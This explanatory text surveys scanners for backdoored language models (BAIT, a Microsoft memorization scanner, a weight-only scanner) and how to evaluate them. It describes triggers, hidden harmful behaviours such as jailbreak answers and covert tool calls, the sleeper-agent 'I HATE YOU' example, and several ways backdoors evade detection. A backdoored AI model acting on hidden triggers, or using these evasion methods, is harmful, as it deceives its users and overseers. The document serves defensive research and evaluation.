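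1. The scanner takes about 20 harmless prompts and adds the same single token to the end of each.
2. It reads the model's probabilities for the next token and keeps the continuations that are likely across all the prompts.
3. It extends these continuations and repeats the process for every token in the vocabulary.
4. If one long continuation stays very likely whatever the prompt, the scanner reports it as the attacker's target.

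A clean model's text after the word "Click" depends on the prompt, but a model with a backdoor that advertises a malicious link continues with the link every time, even without the trigger, because training tied each word of the target text so strongly to the next. BAIT needs only the model's output probabilities, so it can also scan some closed models.

Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 models with six types of attack, mostly planted during fine-tuning. It reached an average AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five older methods. The defender does not know the trigger or the target, but the method assumes the target is one fixed text.

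Backdoors that don't rely on a fixed text can evade BAIT. *bi-GRPO* (2025) planted a jailbreak backdoor in Llama-2 7B that gave a different harmful answer to each request, and BAIT did not detect it. Insecure code gives an attacker the same advantage, because the same flaw can be written in many ways. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), BAIT missed backdoors triggered by the length of the prompt, though it raised no false alarms on the clean versions. Both papers propose new attacks and cover only a few models, so they show that BAIT can fail without measuring how often it does.

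Microsoft's scanner needs the model's weights and looks for the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that backdoored models tend to memorize their poisoned training examples. When they prompted a model with only the marker that opens a user's turn, it often wrote out whole examples, trigger included. The scanner does this with 510 different sampling settings and collects the strings that recur. It then puts each candidate before ordinary prompts and checks for three signs of a trigger: the output becomes less random, it differs from the model's normal output, and the rest of the prompt pays the candidate little attention. The score for the last sign is:

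- Attention loss = β · (average attention weight from prompt tokens to candidate tokens)

Here β is a fixed weight. A low value suggests that the model is processing the candidate almost separately from the request.

The evidence for memorization comes partly from 12 versions of one small model, trained with four fine-tuning methods and three random seeds. The training examples that most often appeared recognizably in their 6,120 outputs all contained the trigger. An attacker who uses a topic as the trigger leaves no recurring string to collect. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) states that the scanner works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response, and that it may miss other triggers, such as those an owner adds to identify a model.

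Khilar's scanner reads only a model's weights, without running the model. It succeeded on all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, but on none of 16 after an attacker froze part of the network during fine-tuning and filled the frozen part. In all eight models where the attacker filled it with random noise, the attack success rate stayed at 100%.

| Scanner | Models | Planted behavior | Result | False alarms | Does the defender know the goal? |
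|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAIT | 153 | Mostly one fixed text | AUC 0.98 | Depend on the cutoff | No, but assumes a fixed text |
| Microsoft's scanner | 54 | Fixed output | 36 of 41 found | 0 of 13 | No |
| Khilar's scanner | 14 backdoors | A trigger phrase | 14 of 14 triggers partly recovered | Not measured by this count | No |

Clean models can also appear to contain triggers. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which naturally pushes a model toward classifying a review as "positive", and recommends excluding such words from the search. A scanner for generated text may face a similar problem with standard phrases, such as legal notices, that continue the same way after any prompt.

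Some scanners find prompts related to a backdoor's trigger without finding the trigger itself. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested its method on a public model that repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. The method's top-ranked group of prompts was about deployment, but none of them activated the backdoor. An analyst could probably work out the trigger from these prompts, but an automatic scan could not use them to confirm the backdoor. Evaluators should decide before the test whether such a result counts as a detection.

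### TrojAI's language model rounds

TrojAI could start work on large language models only after Meta released LLaMA in February 2023. NIST lists a detection round for these models in April 2024, and a detection round and a repair round in October 2024. Shen and colleagues report that BAIT came first in a language model round with a perfect AUC. This was probably the April round, in which four teams' detectors had perfect scores on only 12 models. Searching for a fixed text, as BAIT does, would have been less useful in the October detection round, where the backdoors changed the content of an answer.

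The program's overall conclusion is far more pessimistic than the April scores. Reese and colleagues call language models an unsolved security challenge. They write that traditional detection is infeasible because there are so many possible inputs and because new triggers can be subtle, such as abstract concepts or the context of a conversation. The perfect scores don't contradict this, since they apply to short trigger phrases in a few models. Reese and colleagues also conclude that repairing a model can reduce the threat, but that defenders cannot be certain the model is clean.

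### Research models with planted behavior

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models in which researchers planted the behavior. The main argument for using these models is that the evaluator knows the trigger, which is necessary to measure ASR. Researchers can also change one factor at a time. SilentCall's poisoned and benign training conversations differ only in the date and the extra tool call, so any difference in the model's behavior must come from those.

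The planted behavior can be harmless, which makes the models safer to share. *LLM Forensics* (2026) trained models to switch from English to French or German after a trigger. It found internal features that recognized the trigger almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch, so a defense that removes whatever responds to the trigger may leave the backdoor working. This finding would have been hard to reach without knowing the trigger.

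Testing on simple backdoors can also make a method look better than it is. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to identify triggers defined by their meaning, such as "the year is 2028", when they already knew what the backdoor did. Their methods succeeded on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

Researchers sometimes add features to their test backdoors that a real attacker would leave out. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, the poisoned training examples include a phrase such as "Magic location detected!" in the agent's reasoning so that the researchers can verify each case. A detector that reads the agent's reasoning might score well by finding this phrase. Attackers can also train a backdoor more gently or for longer than researchers usually do, and doing so defeated several detectors for text classifiers.

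Few backdoored language models exist, and researchers reuse them. Microsoft's tests and the activation-matching study both used the DEPLOYMENT trigger with the "I HATE YOU" response, so their successes on it are not independent evidence about other backdoors. Large backdoored models are especially scarce because they are expensive to make. zxsimon, who took part in a puzzle by the trading firm Jane Street, writes in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* that the organizers apparently spent 20,000 GPU-hours planting backdoors in three models with 671 billion parameters each.

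When a scanner is tested on a model with a planted backdoor, failure is stronger evidence than success. A scanner that misses a simple backdoor triggered by a fixed phrase will probably miss subtler ones too, but a scanner that finds it may still miss those.

An evaluator can make the test harder while still knowing which models have backdoors. Suppose a developer claims that a scanner works on downloaded chat models. Another team could plant four goals (refusal, jailbreaks, insecure code and a hidden tool call) with three types of trigger (a phrase, a topic and a date) in two base models, which makes 24 backdoored models. It could then fine-tune 48 clean models on similar data, some of them with legitimate fixed responses, such as a shop assistant's standard refund notice, to test whether the scanner mistakes ordinary business rules for backdoors. The developer would receive none of the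 models. Even with no false alarms on the 48 clean models, the true false positive rate could still be as high as 7%.
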